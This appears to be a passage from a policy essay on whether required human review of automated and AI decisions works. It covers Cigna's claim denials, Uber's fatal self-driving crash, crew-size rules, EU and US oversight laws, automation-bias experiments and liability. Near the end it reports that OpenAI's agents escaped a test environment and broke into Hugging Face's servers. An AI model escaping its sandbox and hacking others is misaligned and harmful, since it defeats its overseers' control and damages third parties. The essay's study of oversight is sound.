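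In 2014 Cigna was paying for every test of the autonomic nervous system without looking at the file. In an internal presentation, its officials estimated that adding the test to PXDX would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. In another document, the company estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial. At that rate, about 890 of these patients would appeal each year, and even if they all won, Cigna would keep most of the savings. Doctors had not been reviewing these claims before either, but because Cigna had paid them all, the lack of review had favored patients rather than the company.

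Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody missed out on care. Muney argued that the system only identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse.

He may be right about most of the denials, since their speed doesn't show how many were wrong. But at least one was wrong. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed twice over a $350 blood test before an outside reviewer decided, seven months after the test, that it had been necessary. The low appeal rate is weak evidence that the denials were correct, because many people will pay a few hundred dollars to avoid a dispute like that. Independent doctors could estimate how many were wrong by reading the complete files for a thousand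 randomly chosen denials.

In 2023, two Cigna members sued the company in a federal court in California, alleging that it broke state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review, The Hospitalist reports. Cigna may not be unusual. Muney said his team had earlier built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare. UnitedHealthcare told ProPublica that its technology allows fast decisions that comply with the law.

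### One operator instead of two

Uber's self-driving test cars used to carry two people. One sat in the driver's seat, watched the road and stood ready to take over. The other followed the car's path on a laptop and noted anything unusual. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person. On March 18, 2018, one of its cars struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

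The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives Uber's reasons for switching from two operators per car to one. A new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person, and the switch allowed the company to test more cars. Cost was probably also part of the reason, though Uber did not say so. A company that halves the crew can run twice as many cars with the same staff, and Uber still employed 254 operators for its 40 cars in Tempe at the time of the crash.

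The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian and was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. It then delayed braking for one second, because Uber's engineers had designed it to avoid braking hard for false alarms and to give the operator time to take over. The operator was looking down toward her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

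The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor supervision of its operators as a contributing factor. It considered the loss of the second operator the loss of a safeguard, because that person might have spotted the danger and their presence reminded the driver of her responsibilities. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash*, Uber had also encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke its rules, which is hard to do when everyone works alone. Each car had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

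A second operator, busy making notes, might still have missed the woman. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in automatic braking because its radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. Volvo's simulations suggest that its system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Removing the second operator was more dangerous because other safeguards were already gone.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. When it resumed in December 2018, it put two people in each car again, limited the speed to 25 mph instead of 45, and installed cameras that raised an alert if the driver looked away from the road for several seconds.

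### From three people in the cockpit to two

Airlines had much better results when they cut flight engineers, who monitored the engines, fuel and electrical systems on many large jets while two pilots flew. Manufacturers automated most of that work, and in the 1980s airlines began to fly new models without an engineer. The main American pilots' union had objected on safety grounds, but a presidential task force concluded in 1981 that two pilots could fly the new jets safely. Accident rates kept falling in the decades that followed, so airlines saved the engineer's pay without any visible loss of safety. Better engines, warning systems and training explain much of the improvement, so it isn't evidence that smaller crews made flying safer.

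Going from two pilots to one would differ from removing the flight engineer, because machines had already taken over most of the engineer's job, while a second pilot still checks the first one's decisions and takes over if the first falls ill. Between 2019 and 2022, the manufacturers Airbus and Dassault applied to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for approval to let one pilot rest during the cruise while the other flies alone, according to Travel Tomorrow. EU rules currently require two pilots at the controls of every commercial passenger jet, according to EASA.

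EASA commissioned research on whether the proposal would be as safe as current practice. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) used interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments, and found several jobs that no available technology does as well as a second pilot. In an earlier simulation study, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was incapacitated, and current sensors are less reliable than pilots at detecting this, particularly when the incapacitation is partial. A pilot who has just woken up can think less clearly for up to 35 minutes, and crews in the simulator found it hard to follow a rule that kept the woken pilot out of decisions for the first 15 minutes. In one scenario, the lone pilot made a mistake in choosing an airport to divert to, and nobody corrected it until the other pilot returned.

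The savings were also doubtful. Manufacturers wanted to reduce the number of pilots on long flights, which carry extra crew so that pilots can take turns resting. But Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit unless regulators also let crews work longer hours, and they found no sign that regulators would. Without that change, airlines would pay for new equipment and training and get little in return.

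EASA concluded that an equal level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with today's cockpits, and that new technology must first be proven with two pilots on board. It had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). In May 2026, EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* recommended that airlines keep two authorized people in the cockpit throughout the flight, so a flight attendant would sit in while one pilot uses the toilet. EASA had recommended this in 2015, then left the decision to airlines a year later. It now cites four serious events since 2012 that occurred while a pilot was alone, including the Germanwings crash of 2015. The recommendation is not binding, and an airline can do without the second person if it shows that its alternative is equally safe.

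In September 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration also ended an exemption that for 40 years had let a single pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets. The decision affected about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The agency cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with its rules (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). But a month later, the agency's head supported looking for another way to allow single pilots to fly these jets (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*).

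### Two people on every train

American freight trains usually carry an engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who looks after the rest of the train and helps watch for signals and hazards. No federal regulation specifically set a minimum crew size until 2024, and by then more railroads had begun running trains with one person. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) began considering a minimum after a train with a one-person crew derailed in the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic in July 2013. Its cargo of crude oil exploded and 47 people died, according to a court ruling published by FindLaw. The accident alone doesn't show that a second crew member would have prevented it.

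The FRA proposed requiring at least two crew members on trains in 2016, then abandoned the idea and tried to override state laws on crew size. An appeals court rejected that attempt because the agency had not followed the required procedures (FreightWaves, *US Circuit Court rejects FRA's actions on train crew size*). In 2024, the FRA issued a rule requiring at least two people on board unless one would be at least as safe, according to the Eleventh Circuit's (2026) summary.

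Railroads told the court that the Federal Railroad Administration's (FRA) two-person crew rule would make labor costs surge, according to Chiem (2024), in *Railroads Ask 11th Circ. To Void New Train Crew Size Rule*. On August 11, 2026, the judges upheld the rule by two to one against a challenge from two industry associations and six railroads, as FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule* reports. According to the law blog Notice & Comment, the railroads had based their cost argument on a Supreme Court decision about the Clean Air Act, which requires regulators to find that a rule is "appropriate", but the railroad safety law has no such requirement. The judges also gave less weight to the predicted costs because the FRA can approve one-person crews in particular cases.

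Opponents say the rule adds very little safety. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* argues that one-person crews have operated safely and that no substantial data shows a need for a second person. If so, the safeguard costs railroads more than it is worth. Still, administrations of both parties have supported the rule. President Biden's administration issued it, and the engineers' union BLET thanked President Trump's for defending it in court.

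### Why some human checks lasted

These cases don't show how often cutting supervision ends badly, because royal commissions and crash investigators write reports only after something has gone wrong. If 1,000 organizations dropped a human check and ten of them had a disaster, someone who read only the official inquiries would see just those ten. Cuts that don't lead to an inquiry can get little attention. Few people outside aviation noticed, for example, when flight engineers disappeared from airliners all over the world.

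The cases are more useful for comparing the conditions under which a human check survived:

| Case | Who bears the harm | When failures come to light | Who defended the human's role | Can an outsider verify the check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Welfare recipients | One debt at a time, over years | Community lawyers, but not senior officials | Only by examining individual debts |
| Cigna | Patients | More than a decade after the system began | Individual patients and some doctors | Not from the denial letter, which a doctor signs |
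| Uber | Other people on the road | Within months, in one crash | No organized profession | Yes, but Arizona supervised testing poorly |
| Airliners | Passengers and pilots | Immediately | Pilots' unions | Yes |
| Trains | Crews and people near the tracks | Immediately | Rail unions | Yes |

Airlines and railroads have all the favorable conditions, so we can't tell from five cases which matters most. They also share one that isn't in the table, which is that their regulators, EASA and the FRA, allow a smaller crew only if it is shown to be as safe as the larger one. When the evidence is unclear, the second person stays. Uber dropped its second operator without a formal safety plan or a dedicated safety manager. A former Cigna official who helped conceive PXDX said executives thought it might fall into "a legal gray zone", but the company's lawyers approved it.

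How soon people notice a failure also seems to matter a lot. Uber's crash led it to restore the second operator within nine months. Each false Robodebt notice, by contrast, looked like a dispute with one debtor, and a tribunal could cancel that person's debt without stopping the next notice. Recipients also had little power over the officials who sent the notices. Pilots have good reason to object to a smaller crew, because they are on the plane, and they are in a much stronger position to do so.

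However, professions defend their jobs whether or not those jobs are still needed. In *Safety Starts With 2*, the International Transport Workers' Federation calls reduced cockpit crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation". It may be right, but American pilots also fought the removal of the flight engineer, so pilots' opposition is weak evidence that a change is dangerous, and the simulator experiments are much better evidence.

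Doctors are a powerful profession too, but that did not protect Cigna's patients. PXDX kept the doctors who signed the denials but removed the work of reading the file, which is harder for a union or professional body to defend than a job. Its removal is also harder for a regulator to detect. An inspector can count the people in a cockpit but can't tell from a signature whether a doctor spent four minutes on a file or one second. Even a headcount would have found nothing wrong in Tempe, where Uber's one operator was in her seat. Any law that requires a person to review an AI system's decisions has the same problem, although companies often hold the evidence a regulator would need. Cigna, for example, sent its doctors a monthly spreadsheet showing how many PXDX cases each had cleared, and one doctor's total for the first two months of 2022 was 121,000.

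## Do laws that require a human reviewer work?

Some laws in Europe and the United States require human oversight of certain automated decisions. A reviewer helps only if she can spot the machine's mistakes and her employer gives her the time and freedom to correct them. Most of these laws describe the reviewer's powers in more detail than how well she has to use them.

### What the law demands

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, medicine and public administration. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reprints the text of Article 14, which requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override its decisions, stop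 it, and stay aware of their own automation bias. Article 26 requires the organization that uses the system to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that Article 14 requires a human who can override the system but doesn't require that person to be present. On that reading, a bank could comply even if nobody looked at a particular loan application. The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border control.

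These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline. Lawmakers delayed them partly because technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law, so until a standard covers oversight, companies have to guess what "effective" means. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has mainly gained time.

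Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, for example when the person consents, but she can then usually demand that a human intervene. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) warn in *Humanwashing* that "solely" creates a loophole, because a company can escape the rule by giving a person a nominal role.

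Regulators and courts have partly closed this loophole. European data protection authorities say that the human's involvement must be more than a "token gesture". In 2023, an Amsterdam appeals court found that Uber's staff played little more than a symbolic part in some automated decisions to remove drivers from its app. Later that year, the EU's highest court ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for banks. It held that a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. So a bank can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having an employee make the final decision, although someone has to bring a case first.

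Some American states have narrower laws. Since January 2025, California has allowed health insurers to use AI in reviewing claims, but only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may decide that care is not medically necessary. The reviewer must consider the patient's medical history and circumstances. Signing in batches, as happened at Cigna, would be hard to reconcile with that duty, but the law sets no minimum time for a review. A Washington State law passed in 2020 requires "meaningful human review" when government agencies use facial recognition to make decisions with legal effects. Reviewers must have training and the authority to change the decision, but the law doesn't specify how many errors they should catch.

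### The case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, is the best-known critic of such rules. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies and argued that people often cannot do the job these policies give them, so the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable. An agency that wants to use a doubtful algorithm can answer its critics by promising that a person will check every decision. If the reviewer misses errors, the agency and the software company can blame the reviewer.

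How much harm this does depends on what the agency would have done without the reviewer. If it would have used the algorithm anyway, even a reviewer who catches one error in ten helps a little, provided she doesn't introduce new errors. If critics would otherwise have stopped the algorithm, the same reviewer has helped the agency adopt it, and nine in ten of its errors go uncorrected.

Wilson and colleagues support Green by citing Vaccaro and co-authors' meta-analysis of more than 100 studies. On average, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone, particularly when making decisions. Adding a person lowered performance where the AI was better than people, but the combination outperformed both where people were better. This suggests that human review could become less useful as AI improves. However, these studies measured overall performance, and a reviewer who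 makes many small decisions slightly worse might still be worth having if she prevents a disaster.

### Do reviewers catch the big mistakes?

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested both parts of Green's argument. They asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American high school students had ranked on a math test. Participants chose whether to get estimates from an algorithm or another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the estimate unchanged, while the other could adjust it first. Participants earned up to 15 Swiss francs for an accurate prediction.

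People in the first group chose the algorithm 66% of the time. Being able to adjust the estimate, a form of human oversight, raised that by seven percentage points but made the predictions slightly worse. They were off by an average of 18.0 percentiles when people could adjust them and 17.4 when they couldn't.

These participants changed 63% of the estimates, so they weren't rubber-stamping them. But they were less likely to adjust an estimate when it was off by at least 26 percentiles (60% of the time, compared with 64% for smaller errors), and they made smaller corrections to those estimates. Even so, most participants believed that a human should almost always monitor important decisions by algorithms.

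A loss of 0.6 percentiles is small, and the reviewers had no expertise and no information that the algorithm lacked. An officer who can ask a welfare recipient for her payslips is in a much better position. The experiment is mainly evidence against using reviewers who see only the same data as the algorithm.

### Better AI, less effort

Reviewers may also try less hard when the AI is good. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. They had to decide which applicants were good enough at math to interview, and Dell'Acqua could check their answers against real test scores. Some recruiters had no AI. The others received recommendations from one of three systems and knew roughly how accurate it was. The results below are for the last 32 applications, after a practice period:

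| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time | AI right over 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per application | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Recruiters' correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

Recruiters spent about 11 seconds less on each application with the 85% system than with the 75% one, a statistically significant difference. The difference in correct decisions was only one percentage point and could easily be due to chance. Recruiters with the weaker AI did better on a second measure, which also accounted for their confidence, but that result was only borderline significant.

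The economist Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. He also notes that recruiters with the 85% system would have been more than ten points more accurate if they had simply accepted its advice. Recruiters with the nearly perfect system overruled it often enough to get about 15% of their decisions wrong. The recruiters would have done better to check even less, so the experiment is good evidence that better AI makes people check less, but weak evidence that checking less lowers accuracy.

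### Doctors and language models

Reviewers lower accuracy more by trusting the AI when it is wrong. A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested this with ChatGPT-4o. The 44 doctors had each completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult the AI's recommendations. Half the doctors received its normal recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

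Doctors given the normal recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If all of it came from the three flawed cases, the second group scored about 28 points lower on those cases. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether bad advice was worse than none. It also had no untrained group, so training may have narrowed the gap, but it didn't close it. This matters for laws that rely on training to make oversight effective.

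Experience helps more, but it doesn't solve the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which may have won the radiologists' trust. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong, probably far more than a hospital would tolerate.

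Reviewers may judge more accurately if they decide before they see the AI's answer. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments in which people judged criminal defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Incorrect advice reduced accuracy more when participants saw it before making their own judgment. But if reviewers must judge every case from scratch, the employer saves little by using AI.

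### How a duty becomes a formality

The people in these experiments had little reason to hurry. In an ordinary business, the employer pays for the reviewer's time and may gain nothing from her corrections.

Suppose an AI rejects 1,000 loan applications a day, 30 of them wrongly, and the law says a person must review every rejection. A careful review takes 12 minutes and catches 70% of the errors. To review every case carefully, the lender needs 25 reviewers, who cost $8,000 a day at $40 an hour and correct 21 wrongful rejections. If it hires one reviewer instead, she costs $320 a day and has 29 seconds per case. She might catch 10% of the errors and correct three wrongful rejections. In both cases, a person reviews every rejection, as the law requires.

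A lender can also hire enough reviewers and still discourage them from disagreeing with the AI. Suppose a reviewer must finish 96 cases in an eight-hour day, which gives her five minutes for each. She can accept the AI's decision with one click, but to override it she has to write a report that takes 20 minutes, as long as she has for four other cases. If she is unsure, she will probably agree with the AI, even if nobody tells her to.

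Some targets limit disagreement with an algorithm more directly. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, had told staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length its algorithm predicted. The company said the algorithm was only a guide and did not decide what insurance would cover. But an employee with that target has almost no room to disagree with the algorithm.

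*LAAF* (2026), a proposed framework for holding AI systems accountable, calls this kind of sign-off "ceremonial" review. It says that substantive review depends partly on whether an institution is willing to bear the cost of an override. That willingness is much harder to create than a legal right for reviewers to disagree. For the lender, the cost of an override includes the reviewer's 20 minutes and the risk that the applicant doesn't repay.

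### Can the duty be tested?

One reply to Green is that regulators should measure oversight instead of assuming it works. Langer and colleagues compare two ways to do this. One is a checklist, which an auditor can use to confirm, for example, that reviewers have had training and that the system has a stop button. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) similarly turns Article 14 into checks such as whether an operator can take control and whether the system records its actions. Checklists are cheap, but the lender with one overworked reviewer could pass this kind of audit.

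The alternative is an experiment in which reviewers do their normal work while researchers measure how many errors they find and whether they override the right decisions. Langer and colleagues note that such experiments require specialists, may need repeating after each software update, and may not carry over from one workplace to another. They suggest using checklists first and experiments when the results are unclear. But a company can get clear results from a checklist and still have ineffective reviewers, so running a small experiment in every workplace would be safer.

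*VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, also treats human review as a safeguard that needs testing like any other. Regulators could write such tests into law in several ways, but there is little evidence so far of how they work when people review AI decisions under commercial pressure.

### Time limits and caseloads

A law could set a minimum time per review or a maximum number of cases per reviewer. A minimum of 12 minutes would cost the lender the full $8,000 a day, which may be more than the reviews are worth, especially if most rejections are obviously correct. Other reviews cost little. Cigna expected to save about $135 each time it denied a particular nerve test. Four minutes of a doctor's time at $150 an hour costs $10, so the company could have paid for a brief look at each file and kept most of the savings.

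A firm can satisfy a minimum review time by leaving the file open while the reviewer does something else. Reviewers who do spend the time may still not pay useful attention, since the recruiters who spent 11 seconds more per application made about as many mistakes. A caseload limit is harder to fake because an inspector can compare the number of decisions with the number of reviewers, but a company might still count part-time staff as full-time or give reviewers other work. These limits work best for ruling out the worst cases, such as a doctor who signs 121,000 denials in two months.

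### Planted errors

Airport security already uses planted errors. Software projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A lender could similarly slip wrongly rejected applications into a reviewer's normal work.

Such a test can be small if it only has to detect rubber-stamping. Out of 20 planted errors, a careful reviewer who catches 70% should find about 14, while a hurried one who catches 10% should find about two. Reviewing 20 extra cases for 12 minutes each costs the lender $160. Estimating the detection rate more precisely takes more planted errors. If reviewers catch 70 of 100, the true rate is probably between 60% and 78%. The larger expense is creating realistic errors and making sure that the fake cases don't affect real customers.

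The firm could cheat by planting obvious errors, warning its staff or testing only its best reviewers. An outside body should write the errors and choose when to insert them. It should also count how often reviewers overturn correct decisions, because someone who overturned every rejection would catch every planted error. The test should not make errors unusually common, because that may make reviewers more alert. With those precautions, planted errors come closest to measuring what the law is supposed to achieve.

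### Published override rates

Most systems can record how often reviewers disagree with them, so publishing the figure takes little extra work. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that staff who use RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it flags go on to reoffend (its positive predictive value). Staff could be rubber-stamping the predictions, but most of the agreement could also be about prisoners whom the tool rates as low risk, where it may usually be right.

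Like the approval rates for Claude Code, an override rate doesn't show how carefully people check. A reviewer who overrides 30 of the lender's 1,000 rejections at random has the same 3% rate as a perfect reviewer, but on average she reverses only about one wrong rejection. A company can also raise its rate by telling staff to make a few harmless changes each day. In Zurich, people changed most of the estimates and made them less accurate. A rate close to zero over thousands of decisions should prompt an inspection, but a law shouldn't set a target for overrides. It would be more useful to publish how often a second, independent reviewer agrees with the overrides and with a sample of unchanged decisions.

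### Authority to stop the system

Article 14 requires a way to stop a high-risk system safely. Using a stop button can cost a lender much more than installing it. If a day without the lender's AI costs $100,000, an employee who suspects that it has started to reject good applicants has to risk a large, visible loss to prevent harm that she can't yet prove. A lender can also install a button that nobody may press without three managers' approval, which complies with the requirement in name only.

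An inspector could run an unannounced drill by giving a reviewer evidence of a serious fault and timing how long the system takes to stop, though the company would lose some business during the drill. The law could also protect employees who stop a system in good faith from dismissal or lost pay. But the authority to stop a system is useful only if reviewers can recognize a fault, so it can't replace testing which faults they catch.

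### Saving review for the worst mistakes

Regulators could require careful review only when a mistake would do serious harm or be impossible to undo. A surgeon can't undo an operation the way a bank can reverse a wrongly rejected application. Article 14 already says that oversight should match the risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests having people approve individual decisions only when the stakes are high or the person affected is vulnerable, and monitor the rest for problems.

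The lender would pay $800 a day instead of $8,000 if its staff reviewed only the 100 most doubtful rejections, but the AI has to be able to identify them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems that were almost equally accurate when they worked alone. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its tasks and the other 29.6%.

A firm could evade the rule by classifying its decisions as low-risk or splitting a large payment into several small ones. Many small decisions can also add up to great harm, as the robodebts did. The rule should therefore count the combined effect of similar decisions and require careful review of a random sample of the small ones. Officers who compared a few hundred robodebts with payslips would probably have found the faulty averaging within weeks.

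### Who has to prove that review works?

Green would go further than testing reviewers after a system is in use. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan. This would put the burden of proof on the agency, much as aviation and railroad regulators put it on companies that want smaller crews.

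Such studies would delay useful systems as well as bad ones, and a small town could not afford many of them. Agencies could share results when they use the same software for the same kind of decision, though Langer and colleagues' warning about differences between workplaces would still apply. An agency could comply in name only by letting the software company design an easy test. But if a fair test showed that reviewers caught almost no errors, the agency could no longer use their signatures to defend the algorithm. It would have to fix the algorithm, give the reviewers better information and more time, or stop using it.

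## Can liability, insurance or agreements make oversight worth paying for?

A legal duty to review decisions doesn't change what a company gains from reviewing them carefully. A lender that must have a person review every rejection still saves money by hiring one reviewer when it needs 25. Other measures are meant to make careful review more profitable or cheaper, or to stop rivals from gaining an advantage by skipping it.

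### Making the company pay for the harm

In the payments example, a company that bears only a fifth of the harm gains $1.40 from a $5 review of the old agent's work, so it won't pay for one. If courts make it compensate everyone it harms, the review is worth $7 to it, so it hires reviewers. No regulator has to decide how long a review should take, and the company can use a cheaper safeguard if it finds one that works.

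The American judge Learned Hand used nearly the same calculation in 1947, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while its attendant was ashore. Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent for failing to take a precaution that costs less than the chance of an accident multiplied by the loss, and concluded that someone should have been aboard during working hours.

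By Hand's rule, a company that skips reviews of the old agent's payments is negligent. The better agent errs 0.2% of the time, so a review prevents only $2.80 of losses, less than the review costs. Skipping it is therefore not negligent, and the people harmed bear their own losses. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. It would make the same decision about reviews as under the negligence rule, but it may automate less. Suppose a task is worth $5 to the company, the better agent costs $2, and errors cost $4 on average, of which $3.20 falls on others. Under the negligence rule, the company earns $2.20 from automating the task, even though doing so causes a dollar more harm than good. Under strict liability, it would lose that dollar, so it would not automate the task. Cheap agents make many more of these harmful tasks profitable under the negligence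 rule, which strengthens the case for strict liability.

Either rule works only if victims can recover their losses. A rejected loan applicant usually doesn't know that an AI made a mistake, or that the reviewer had 29 seconds to notice it. Cigna expected about one patient in 20 to appeal. If the same share of victims recovered their losses, a review would be worth only $1.68 to the payments company. About 64% would have to recover in full before the company would pay $5 for a review. Courts could offset the low recovery rate by awarding 20 times the loss, but the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and most European courts don't award them.

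A company also can't pay out more than it owns, so a small one has little reason to guard against a $10 million disaster. Cheap agents probably make this problem worse. One person with a few subscriptions may soon be able to run a payment service that used to need a staffed office, and that person has much less to lose. A large company can also put its riskiest agents in a subsidiary with few assets.

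### What the law covers

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive to help people harmed by AI prove fault, but withdrew it in 2025. The EU's main remaining instrument is a revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for defects. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If a claim is probably true but the technology is too complex for the victim to prove it, courts can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

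However, the directive covers injuries, damage to private property and lost personal data, not purely financial losses. A supplier who loses money because an agent paid the wrong account can't claim under it, and neither can a rejected borrower. The directive is also aimed mainly at manufacturers, while the company that uses the agent usually decides whether to review its work. Victims of ordinary office mistakes therefore depend on national negligence and contract law.

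The United States leaves most of these questions to state law. The California Attorney General's Office has advised companies that they must comply with existing state laws when they develop, sell or use AI. It also opposed a ten-year ban on state AI rules, which the US Senate rejected in July 2025. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants from arguing that they aren't responsible because an AI acted autonomously.

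California is now testing how far its older laws reach. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On November 16, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled the public and knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Bonta calls this a public nuisance, which in law means conduct that endangers the community, and considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

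Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Taking away profits could work where ordinary damages fail. If a company saves $5 on each review it skips and a court takes the $5, skipping reviews no longer pays, even if nobody can find the victims. But a court would struggle to calculate how much a research lab earned by being careless. The case is also unusual because the victim was a well-known company and OpenAI announced the incident itself. An attorney general might never hear about an agent that costs 10,000 people $50 each.

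Other states have sued OpenAI over harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to its users. Florida's suit also names the company's chief executive, Sam Altman (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). If courts accept claims against executives, those at companies with few assets could no longer count on bankruptcy to protect them.

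### When an insurer sets the price

An insurer can charge a company a lower premium for reviewing its agent's payments. If the payments company is liable for every error, insuring the old agent costs at least $10 per payment without reviews and $3 with them. A company that spends $5 on a review saves $7 on its premium. Insurers can also learn what works sooner than their clients can, because they see more errors. If a hundred clients made 10,000 payments each, their insurer would see about 5,000 errors, while each client would see only about 50.

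But if the insurer can't tell which clients review their payments, it must charge them all the same premium, and a client that spends $5 on a review gets nothing back. Insurance then removes the incentive that liability created. Insurers usually limit this problem by making the client pay part of each loss. If the client pays the first $500 of a $2,000 error, a review is worth $1.75 to it, which is still less than the $5 it costs.

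Insurers can demand better precautions, but they may do so late, as they did with hacking. For years they sold cheap policies against it and asked few questions. Many began to require measures such as two-step logins only after ransomware claims rose sharply around 2020. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports a warning from Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence to help insurers price AI risks, that insurers could repeat the mistake with AI.

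Many insurers have instead decided not to cover AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. By August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers as preparing to exclude AI risk. In November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies. Kenneally believes insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it. Many policies still don't mention AI, and *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) relays a warning that this could lead to disputed claims.

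An insurance exclusion should encourage oversight because it leaves the whole loss with the company, but only if the company knows about it. Lucas reports that most clients haven't checked what their policies cover. A company that wrongly believes it is insured has little reason to pay for reviews, and its victims may be unable to get compensation from either the company or an insurer.

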